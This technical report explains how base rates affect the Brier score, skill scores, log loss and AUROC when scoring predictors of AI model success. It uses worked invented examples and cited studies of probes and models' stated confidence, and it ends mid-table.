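# Base rates and pooled versus per-task scoring of AI success predictors

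## Success predictors and the success rate of the evaluated model

A success predictor takes an item (a question, a coding problem, or any other prompt with a gradable result) and returns a score, usually a probability, for how likely a particular AI model, called the evaluated model, is to get that item right. The evaluated model's average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show which items it will get right. The predictor can be a separate program, a small classifier attached to the evaluated model's internal activations, or the evaluated model itself, when a user asks it how likely it is to succeed.

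Let x be what the predictor receives about an item and v the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The predictor is a function a with values between 0 and 1, and a(x) estimates P(v = 1 | x). *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation for this estimate.

The outcome v can be defined in several ways, because language models usually sample their answers at random and can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's expected success rate as the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and estimates it from up to 50 samples. The paper also uses yes-or-no outcomes: whether the model's single most deterministic answer is correct, whether the majority answer among several samples is correct, or whether at least one sample is correct.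 Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, solved 52.5% of the paper's maths items with deterministic answers but 58.3% with a majority vote over five samples. The outcome can also depend on the documents supplied with a question. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, a 2026 paper on models that can look things up before answering, treats a question with two documents and the same question with five as different inputs, each with its own probability of success.

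### Uses

The oldest use of success predictors is to decide which items to decline. In the classical reject option, the model runs first, and a threshold rule sends the item to a human if the probability of the model's answer is too low for the error that the user can tolerate. This wastes the computation on every rejected answer. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, made the decision before running the model. They trained a small predictor on the evaluation records of 26 language models on reformatting dates, names and similar data. It separated GPT-3's successes from its failures nearly as well as GPT-3's own output probabilities did.

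An item that one model will probably fail can also go to another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used predicted success to choose which model in a pool would answer each query. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Benchmark designers want predictions because testing agents is expensive. One run of a coding agent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict success on coding problems that no agent has attempted yet.

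### Assessors, probes and stated confidence

An external assessor is a separate model that learns from records of the evaluated model's past successes and failures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built one for each of 15 evaluated models. A language model rated each of 16,108 items on 18 scales of demand, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of social science, and on how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then turned those 19 ratings into a probability of success. Each forest took about four seconds to train. A fine-tuned language model that received the raw question text predicted success about as well on familiar kinds of items, but it needed 300 hours of GPU time per evaluated model, and its predictions worsened more on benchmarks excluded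 from its training.

An internal probe uses the evaluated model's own activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the prompt through the model, recorded the activations at one layer just before the answer began, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict success. The method requires access to the model's internals but not a generated answer. It should also be compared with methods that need little compute, because a prompt's wording alone can be quite predictive of success. For one of their models on code, a classifier that used only word frequencies did slightly better than the probe. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on the hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter model can compete with more complex systems for choosing between models.

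Stated confidence is the probability a model gives when asked, so it requires no training. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to attach a probability to each before trying it. The model settled nine of the 87 problems that remained after the researchers removed those that were already solved or badly posed.

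Models can be asked to rate more than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer items from 38 tasks and then rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence, the effort involved, their ability and several other qualities. Effort and ability ratings often separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. An effort rating of 7 is not a probability, but it can still be a useful score, which suggests that separating right answers from wrong ones is a different virtue from giving accurate probabilities.

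### Calibration and discrimination

The success rate is the share of items that the evaluated model gets right. For the conjectures it is 9/87, or 0.103. Statisticians would call it the base rate of the prediction problem, which is the chance of success for an item when nothing else is known about it.

A success rate describes how one model performs on one set of items. Across the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested on their demand scales, it ranged from 0.102 for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 0.843 for OpenAI's o1, on identical items. A task is a group of items scored together, which may be a whole benchmark, one subject within a benchmark, or a single question sampled many times. Papers on coding agents often use "task" for one coding problem, which this report calls an item. Each evaluated model has a separate success rate on each task, and much of the difficulty in scoring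 predictors comes from combining tasks with different rates.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Among all the items to which a calibrated predictor gives 0.8, the evaluated model gets 80% right, and likewise for every other value:

P(v = 1 | a(x) = p) = p, for every p that the predictor uses.

Real predictors often use too many different values for this check to work value by value, so researchers sort the predictions into bands and compare the average prediction in each band with its success rate. The average of the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of items in each band, is the expected calibration error. A cruder check compares the average prediction across all items with the overall success rate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, use this comparison to define overconfidence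 as the mean predicted probability minus the true success rate. Every model they tested on 1,140 Python problems was overconfident. A predictor can pass the cruder check without being calibrated, because overestimates on some items can cancel out underestimates on others.

Discrimination is the ability to score successes above failures, and it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn success has a higher score than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting as one half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every success scores higher than every failure.

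A predictor can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose a model gets 60% of a task's items right and the predictor gives 0.6 to every item. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but successes and failures all get the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between items. Zhou and colleagues make this point about average accuracy, the natural baseline in AI evaluation, and add that its calibration holds only while new items come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the same model gets only 30% right on a harder task, a constant prediction of 0.6 overestimates its success rate by 0.3.

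The conjecture study comes close to the opposite case. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities averaged 0.617 and added up to about 54 expected solutions, against nine real ones. Their order was still informative:

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

Khaitan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.714, which should be treated with caution because it rests on nine successes. Five of these came from two clusters of linked problems, and a single line of argument solved each cluster, so there were fewer than nine independent successes. The model also chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or above, so its judgement of less promising problems is untested. The evidence that the model was overconfident is much stronger, because luck can't plausibly explain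 nine solutions when 54 were expected.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Halving all of a predictor's probabilities may ruin its calibration, but it leaves the order of the items, and therefore discrimination, unchanged. Similarly, given enough past outcomes, an analyst can often find an adjustment that lowers badly inflated probabilities to realistic levels without reordering the items. Such an adjustment cannot improve the constant predictor's discrimination, because every item would still have the same probability.

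Which property matters more depends on how the predictions are used. A mathematician with time for 17 of the 87 conjectures needs only a ranking. Of the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 0.75 or higher, four were solved (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). The probabilities were far too high, but that does not affect which conjectures the mathematician should choose.

Decisions with a fixed payoff are different. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. With success probability p, the expected profit from accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. An overconfident model accepts too many. GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident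 through nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. After seeing its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profit rose even though its discrimination did not improve. Its stated probabilities fell only a little, so most of the gain came from greater caution about acting on them. Still, the case shows that a better decision rule can raise profit without better ranking of the items.

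### Two predictors to compare

The following invented example compares different metrics. Model A succeeds on 60 of 100 items. Its predictor gives a success probability of 0.9 to 50 of the items and 0.3 to the other 50. Model B succeeds on 190 of 200 items. Its predictor gives 0.98 to 150 of the items and 0.86 to the other 50. The outcomes are as follows.

| Evaluated model | Predicted probability | Items | Successes | Failures |
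|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| A | 0.30 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 0.98 | 150 | 147 | 3 |
| B | 0.86 | 50 | 43 | 7 |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated. For Model A, 45 of the 50 items given a probability of 0.9 succeed, as do 15 of the 50 given 0.3. For Model B, 147 of the 150 items given 0.98 succeed, as do 43 of the 50 given 0.86. Both predictors also discriminate to some degree, since for each model the group with the higher probability succeeds more often. The models differ in their overall success rates, which are 0.60 for Model A and 0.95 for Model B.

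The usual metrics rank the two predictors differently, and each predictor has an advantage. A's predictor splits the items into a group that mostly succeeds and a group that mostly fails, which is useful for deciding which items to hand over to a human. B's predictor accurately gives even its doubtful items a probability of 0.86, but a user who declined all 50 of them would lose 43 correct answers to avoid seven wrong ones. However, B's probabilities are close to the outcome on almost every item, whereas half of A's items have a probability of 0.3 and nearly a third of those succeed.

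## The Brier score depends on the success rate

The Brier score measures how far a predictor's probabilities are from the outcomes. For each item, subtract the outcome v (1 or 0) from the predicted probability a(x) and square the result. The Brier score is the mean of these squares over the N items:

BS = (1/N) Σ (a(x) − v)².

Lower Brier scores are better, and a predictor that gives every task a 0.5 chance of success always scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper, so a predictor minimises its expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

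A predictor can still score well while knowing nothing about individual items. Suppose the evaluated model's success rate is q and the predictor gives every item the same probability c. The successes, a share q of the items, each contribute (1 − c)², and the failures each contribute c²:

BS = q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

The best constant is therefore the success rate itself, and it scores q(1 − q).

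| Success rate q | Brier score of a constant prediction of q |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The values are symmetric, so a model that succeeds on 5% of items gives the same 0.0475 as one that succeeds on 95%.

In the running example, the squared errors of A's predictor add up to 15 over 100 items, for a Brier score of 0.15. For B's predictor, they add up to 8.96 over 200 items, for a score of 0.0448. Lower is better, and B's score is less than a third of A's. Most of that difference comes from Model B's higher success rate rather than from its predictor. A constant prediction of 0.95 would score 0.0475 for Model B, while a constant prediction of 0.6 would score 0.24 for Model A.

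*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a change in the items can raise the Brier score more than a prediction error does. If a model fails an item 10% of the time, a prediction that is off by 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.1², or 0.01. Replacing that item with one the model fails 20% of the time raises the expected score by 0.07, even if the prediction is perfect. The paper, written for medical researchers, also includes simulated predictions for different groups of patients. Predictions that were all 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064 in one group, while perfect predictions scored 0.168 in another group whose outcomes were harder to foresee.

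### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To derive them, sort the items into groups that share the same prediction. Group k holds a share w_k of the items, has the prediction p_k and has an observed success rate o_k. Within a group the prediction is constant, so the earlier result applies and the group's mean squared error is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaged over the groups, the second part equals q(1 − q) minus the variance of the group success rates around q. This gives

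BS = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − q)² + q(1 − q),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the score of the constant prediction.

| Predictor | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
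|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0448 |

A's two groups have success rates 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average of 0.6, so its resolution is 0.3², or 0.09. B's larger group is only 0.03 above the average of 0.95 and its smaller group is 0.09 below it, so its resolution is 0.75 × 0.03² + 0.25 × 0.09², or 0.0027.

Reliability and resolution depend on the predictor, while uncertainty depends only on the evaluated model and the items. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can repair reliability but can't raise resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses both terms as differences between Brier scores. Replacing each prediction with the observed success rate of its group lowers the Brier score by the reliability term. The Brier score of these recalibrated predictions is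 lower than that of the constant prediction by the resolution term.

These estimates need a reasonable number of items per group. If a predictor gives every item a different probability, each group contains one item and has a success rate of 0 or 1. The resolution then equals its maximum, q(1 − q), even if the probabilities are random, and the reliability term is inflated to match. Analysts therefore combine similar probabilities into bins, although this makes the equation only approximate because predictions within a bin differ. Even with binning, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition overstates how good the score could become after recalibration, which matters most in small samples.

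### The Brier skill score

A skill score compares a predictor with a reference. The Brier skill score usually takes the constant prediction of the overall success rate as its reference:

BSS = 1 − BS / (q(1 − q)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than the constant prediction, and a negative score means worse. A's predictor scores 0.09/0.24 = 0.375 and B's scores 0.0027/0.0475, or about 0.06, so A's predictor ranks higher, the reverse of the ranking by raw Brier score.

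Poor calibration can make the skill score negative even when the order of the predictions is informative. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities for the 87 conjectures have a Brier score of about 0.35, estimated from the bands in the earlier table, whereas a constant prediction of 9/87 would have scored 0.093. The skill score is therefore nearly −3, almost entirely because the model was overconfident.

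Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, published results that show how misleading raw Brier scores can be. They trained probes on easy questions, which the evaluated models nearly always got right, and tested them on both easy and hard ones. The table shows the scores of their basic probe for Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. The probe predicts success before the model answers. The constant's score and the skill score follow from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

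| Test set | Success rate | Constant's Brier score | Probe's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (grade-school science) | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.026 | −0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, science and technical subjects) | 0.680 | 0.218 | 0.219 | −0.01 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 0.551 | 0.247 | 0.312 | −0.26 |

The probe's raw score on ARC-Easy is one-twelfth of its score on GPQA, but its skill is about the same on both. Hager and colleagues observe that probes get worse as accuracy falls, and cite the rise in Brier score from 0.219 on MMLU-Pro to 0.312 on GPQA. That deterioration is mostly real, because the constant's score rises by only 0.03 between the two datasets. The negative skill values slightly understate the probe's performance, because the constant uses the test set's success rate, which isn't available to a probe trained on other questions.

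Wheatcroft (2019) objects in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a skill score of 1 requires certainty about every outcome, which is often unattainable. In Hoessly's simulations, when the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting them exactly gave a median Brier score of 0.167. Always predicting the base rate would score 0.25, so even the best possible predictor would have a skill score of only about 0.33. The same limit applies when a language model samples its answers at random. If every question had exactly a 60% chance of success, no predictor could expect to beat a constant prediction of 0.6. A skill score near zero can therefore mean that the predictor is poor or that the chance of success varied little between questions.

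### Success rates near 0 or 1

Resolution is the variance of the group success rates, which all lie between 0 and 1 and average q. So it can't exceed q(1 − q), and it reaches that limit only if each group contains only successes or only failures. When the evaluated model succeeds on 95% of items, even a perfect predictor can improve on the constant's Brier score by only 0.0475.

Dividing by q(1 − q) adjusts for this limit, but it doesn't make the skill score independent of the success rate. A's predictor gives its low probability to 35 of the 40 failures (87.5%) and 15 of the 60 successes (25%). Suppose that these two percentages stay fixed while the success rate of the evaluated model changes, and that the predictor remains perfectly calibrated:

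| Success rate | Success rate in low group | Success rate in high group | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.150 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.117 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.043 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The predictor separates successes from failures equally well in every row, but its Brier score improves while its skill score falls sharply. When failures are rare, even a group that contains most of them consists mainly of successes, so the group's success rate stays close to the average. The same happens near a success rate of 0, where successes are rare.

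This changes how to read the comparison between A and B. At a success rate of 0.95, A's predictor would have a skill score of 0.09 against B's 0.06. It is the better of the two, but most of the gap between 0.375 and 0.06 comes from the success rates of the evaluated models. (Winkler's score, covered below with other scores for several evaluated models, adjusts for the success rate differently.)

A small denominator also magnifies small errors. If all predictions are 0.05 too high, the reliability term is 0.0025. This lowers the skill score by 0.01 at a success rate of 0.5, by 0.05 at 0.95 and by 0.25 at 0.99. This probably happened with the Phi-4 probe on ARC-Easy. It ranked the items fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.739, but an expected calibration error of 0.065 was enough to make its Brier score worse than the constant's. A second probe, which read the model's state after the answer, had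 a Brier score of 0.020 against the constant's 0.021. Because the published figures are rounded, its skill score could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.07.

Chance also affects the skill score when there are few failures, and B's predictor has only ten. Moving two of the seven failures in its 0.86 group to its 0.98 group would lower its skill score from 0.057 to 0.006. The same change would lower the score of A's predictor from 0.375 to 0.275, which is a larger drop, but the predictor would still clearly beat the constant. At a success rate of 0.99, a test of 100 independent items has a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would make the denominator zero and the skill score undefined.

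Wheatcroft shows that the division also creates a bias. When two equally good forecasting systems have independent errors that follow the same normal distribution, the expected skill score of one relative to the other, based on mean squared error over N forecasts, is −2/(N − 2) rather than 0. That is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for 100. Simulations with the Brier score also showed a bias, but its size depends on the reference, so it may differ when the reference is the constant success rate instead of a rival system. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. For the running example, the differences are 0.09 and 0.0027. Differences avoid the unstable division, but they are again limited to at most q(1 − q), so they are best suited to comparing predictors for the same evaluated model on the same items.

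### Log loss

Log loss, the main alternative to the Brier score, is −ln a(x) for a success and −ln(1 − a(x)) for a failure. It depends on the success rate in much the same way as the Brier score. If the success rate is q, always predicting q gives an average log loss of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is 0.693 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.199 at 0.95 and 0.056 at 0.99. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split into terms for reliability and resolution, as the Brier score does.

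The running example shows the same reversal. B's predictor has the lower log loss, 0.175 against 0.468, but A's has the higher skill score, 0.30 against 0.12. In practice, log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident errors. If a predictor gives a 0.98 probability of success and the attempt fails, the Brier penalty is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The log loss penalty is 3.9, and it grows without limit as the prediction approaches 1.

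### Language models' ratings of their own answers

Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied Murphy's decomposition to 12 models' ratings of confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. The models always gave their confidence rating last. The standard set of items drew on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and the hard set drew on more difficult benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam.

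To treat the ratings as probabilities, the researchers rescaled them to a 0–1 scale and reversed the effort ratings, assuming that more effort means a lower chance of success. They then sorted the items into bins of roughly equal size and calculated calibration error (Murphy's reliability term) and resolution. The table averages their published values over the 12 models.

| Rating | Calibration error, standard | Resolution, standard | Calibration error, hard | Resolution, hard |
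|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

Effort is best in every column. Resolution minus calibration error measures how much a rating improves on always predicting the model's own success rate. On average, effort beats this constant prediction by only 0.004 on each set, while ability and confidence do worse than it. Rescaled confidence beats it for two of 12 models on the standard set and for none on the hard set. Used directly as probabilities, most of these ratings are therefore worse than the model's average accuracy. Their resolution is positive, so they still carry some information, which recalibration could make usable. Part of that information may be about which tasks are easy rather than which items are easy, and separating the two requires a reference for each task.

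The calibration figures also depend on the rescaling, which sets the lowest observed rating to 0 and the highest to 1. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of its self-esteem have a calibration error of 0.709 on the standard set. An error that large requires rescaled ratings close to 0 on items the model mostly got right, so nearly all of its ratings were probably at the bottom of the range it used. If so, the error is a poor measure of how well the model judges its answers. Resolution is less sensitive to the rescaling, because the order of the ratings stays the same.

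The researchers left uncertainty out of their comparisons because it is identical for all ratings of one model on one set. Raw Brier scores would therefore have ranked a single model's ratings in the same order, apart from small effects of binning, but would not have shown why some ratings scored better than others. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effort ratings have a calibration error of 0.013 and a resolution of 0.054, compared with 0.039 and 0.071 for its ability ratings. The effort ratings get the better Brier score, but the ability ratings separate right answers from wrong ones more strongly and would probably be the better choice after recalibration.

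Comparisons between models would have been more misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's effort ratings on the hard set have a calibration error of 0.010 and a resolution of 0.052, almost the same as Claude's. But Gemini got about 52% of the hard items right and Claude about 28%, so their uncertainty terms are roughly 0.25 and 0.20. Their Brier scores are about 0.21 for Gemini and 0.16 for Claude, and almost all of the difference comes from the success rates.

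## What the success rate does and does not change in AUROC

To compute AUROC, pair every success with every failure. A pair earns one point if the success has the higher score and half a point if the scores are equal, and AUROC is the average over all pairs:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of a random success and a random failure. The curve in the name plots the share of successes above a threshold against the share of failures above it, for every possible threshold. The area under that curve equals this average.

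In the running example, Model A's 60 successes and 40 failures make 2,400 pairs, and Model B's 190 successes and 10 failures make 1,900.

| Pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success has the higher score | 45 × 35 = 1,575 | 147 × 7 = 1,029 |
| Scores are equal | 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 | 147 × 3 + 43 × 7 = 742 |
| Failure has the higher score | 15 × 5 = 75 | 43 × 3 = 129 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 |

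When a predictor uses only two scores, AUROC simplifies to ½ + (h − f)/2, where h is the share of successes with the higher score and f is the share of failures with it. A's and B's predictors have similar values of h (0.75 and 0.77) and differ mainly in f (0.125 and 0.30).

The success rate doesn't appear in either formula. Suppose a researcher adds 60 more successes to Model A's test set, with the same split of 45 high scores and 15 low ones. The success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, every count in A's column doubles, and AUROC stays at 0.81. In the earlier table, A's predictor kept the same h and f while the success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.99. Its skill score fell from 0.40 to 0.02, but its AUROC would be 0.81 in every row.

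This makes AUROC attractive for comparing predictors across evaluated models with different success rates, as PredictaBoard does. But the invariance holds only if the distribution of scores among successes and the distribution among failures both stay the same. Adding or removing items at random within each class preserves them. An improvement in the model usually changes them, because particular failures become successes and their scores move from one distribution to the other.

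### When the evaluated model improves

Suppose a new version of Model A gets all the same items right as the old version, plus some that the old version got wrong. The predictor is an external assessor that nobody has retrained, so it gives each item the same score as before.

| Change in Model A | Success rate | Successes, high / low score | Failures, high / low score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
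| None | 0.60 | 45 / 15 | 5 / 35 | 0.81 |
| Fixes 30 low-scored failures | 0.90 | 45 / 45 | 5 / 5 | 0.50 |
| Fixes the 5 high-scored failures | 0.65 | 50 / 15 | 0 / 35 | 0.88 |
| Fixes 32 failures regardless of score | 0.92 | 49 / 43 | 1 / 7 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the new model fails on 10% of the items in each group, so the scores no longer indicate which items it will fail, and an AUROC of 0.50 is correct. The scores are identical to those in the first row, so the lower AUROC does not mean that the predictor itself got worse. In the third row the predictor looks better, again without any change to it.

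The last row shows that AUROC falls even when progress is untargeted, with the model fixing 80% of the failures in each group. The newly fixed items have the same mix of scores as the remaining failures, so pairs between the two average 0.5. The 60 old successes still average 0.8125 per pair. The new AUROC is therefore (60 × 0.8125 + 32 × 0.5)/92, or 0.70. AUROC would hold steady in this example only if the failures the model fixes had higher scores than those that remain.

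These calculations hold the scores fixed, which is appropriate when an old assessor is applied to a new model. Stated confidence is harder to analyse because it comes from the evaluated model, so a new version of the model changes both the outcomes and the scores. A rise in AUROC may then come from either change.

### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate the two for several pairs of models. The atlas covers 33 language models and 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, with 250 questions in each of six subject groups. Each model answered each question in a fresh conversation and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Some runs stopped early, and 46,157 usable responses remain. AUROC over all of a model's questions ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model,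 to 0.806 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

A single independent researcher wrote the atlas, and its first version contained a serious error. When the software couldn't find a confidence value in a response, it inserted 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 responses from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the first version presented the resulting AUROC of 0.530 as a distinct kind of failure. All the figures here come from the second version, where the 518 genuine responses give an AUROC of 0.800. Cacioli published the data, the code and a list of the withdrawn claims, so other researchers can check the corrections.

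For the paired analysis, Cacioli took the questions that an earlier model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. If the later model answers such a question correctly, it has removed an error. If it is still wrong but less confident, it is better at monitoring its own answers.

| Earlier and later model | AUROC | Confident errors of earlier model | Share fixed | Change in confidence where still wrong |
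|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 → 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708 → 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798 → 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |

Cacioli interprets the Gemma step as mainly error removal and the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 as better monitoring. Gemma 4 was still very confident in its new mistakes, with a mean confidence of 90.8 on the 32 questions that only it got wrong.

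Opus 4.5 made 79 errors and Opus 4.1 made 86, so the small change in success rate can't explain much of the rise in AUROC. Mean confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2 on questions both models got wrong. It fell by nearly as much, from 85.7 to 77.9, on questions that only Opus 4.1 got wrong. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to be less confident than Opus 4.1 on hard questions in general, including those it gets right. This still raises AUROC, because most successes are on easier questions.

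"Error removal" explains Gemma's gain less well. As the invented example showed, removing errors raises AUROC only if those errors had relatively high scores. All of Gemma 3 27B's 321 errors had a confidence of at least 70, so the analysis doesn't show that Gemma 4 fixed the most confident ones. Gemma 4's confidence ratings were also quite different, with a rank correlation of only 0.36 with Gemma 3's across questions. Mean confidence rose from 94.8 to 97.2 on the errors Gemma 4 fixed and fell slightly on the errors that persisted, so some of the gain probably came from better scores. The published data allow a direct test, which is to recompute AUROC using Gemma 4's outcomes and Gemma 3's confidence ratings.

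Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, claim that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They find AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature on factual questions. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions also discards 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. A trend in AUROC alone can't confirm or refute their claim, because learning new facts can raise or lower AUROC.

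The atlas does not show a simple relation between success rate and AUROC. Applied and professional subjects had the lowest mean success rate of the six subject groups (0.828) and the highest mean AUROC (0.750). Humanities had the highest success rate (0.922) and an AUROC of 0.688. Within models, the correlation between success rate and AUROC across subject groups was 0.01.

### Small numbers of failures

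A high success rate also makes AUROC imprecise. AUROC is the average, over all failures, of the share of successes that score above each failure, with ties counting half. Model B has only ten failures, so each one determines a tenth of its predictor's AUROC. A failure in the 0.86 group adds 0.89 to the average's sum, and a failure in the 0.98 group adds 0.39. Moving two failures from the 0.86 group to the 0.98 group would reduce AUROC from 0.74 to 0.64.

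A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of AUROC from its value and the size of each class. Let A be the AUROC, m the number of items in the positive class and n the number in the negative class. Then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. These estimates assume score distributions that treat the two classes differently, so the result depends on which class the analyst calls positive.

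The atlas has 198 combinations of model and subject group, with a median of 20 errors each. For 20 failures, 230 successes and an AUROC of 0.76, the standard error is 0.046 if successes are the positive class and 0.064 if failures are. The 95% interval therefore extends about 0.09 to 0.13 on either side of the AUROC. This agrees well with Cacioli's intervals, which had a median total width of 0.20 and were obtained by repeatedly resampling the questions.

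With successes as the positive class, ten times as many successes would lower the AUROC's standard error only from 0.046 to 0.042, while ten times as many failures would halve it to 0.023. By the same formula, the 0.08 gap between A's and B's predictors has a standard error of at least 0.08, so the data are compatible with no difference.

A repeated run in the atlas illustrates the instability. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart. The two runs matched in correctness on 98.5% of the questions, but AUROC rose from 0.697 with 35 errors to 0.759 with 38. In formal reasoning, it rose from 0.609 with three errors to 0.757 with five.

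Resampling can also hide the problem. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in natural science, the atlas gives an AUROC of 0.485 with a 95% interval from 0.470 to 0.497, although the model made only seven errors. The interval would be this narrow if all seven errors and nearly all the correct answers had the highest confidence value. Resampling would then never produce an error with low confidence. Yet if 30% of the model's errors on such questions had low confidence, a sample of seven would contain none of them about 8% of the time, and the true AUROC could be around 0.64. Cacioli concludes from the intervals that the gap between this result and the model's 0.889 on applied subjects isn't sampling noise. A real gap is likely, but the interval for natural science is much too narrow.

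Overall AUROCs are more dependable than those for single subject groups. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the overall AUROCs from the two halves correlated at 0.87 across models. The pattern of a model's results across the six subject groups typically correlated at only 0.16 between the halves.

### Task performance and meta-d′

Psychologists met a related problem when they studied how well people judge their own answers. They call the original task type 1 and the judgement of one's own answer type 2, so the AUROC of a person's confidence ratings is the type-2 AUROC. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that the type-2 AUROC changes with performance on the original task, even if the person's ability to use the available evidence stays the same. For example, someone who guesses every answer has no way to tell which guesses are right.

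The table shows the type-2 AUROC implied by a signal detection model of a task with two possible answers. In the model, each item produces internal evidence that varies normally, with a standard deviation of 1, around one of two means. The distance between the means is d′. An unbiased observer chooses the answer on whichever side of the midpoint the evidence falls, and an ideal observer's confidence increases with the distance from the midpoint.

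| d′ | Success rate | Type-2 AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
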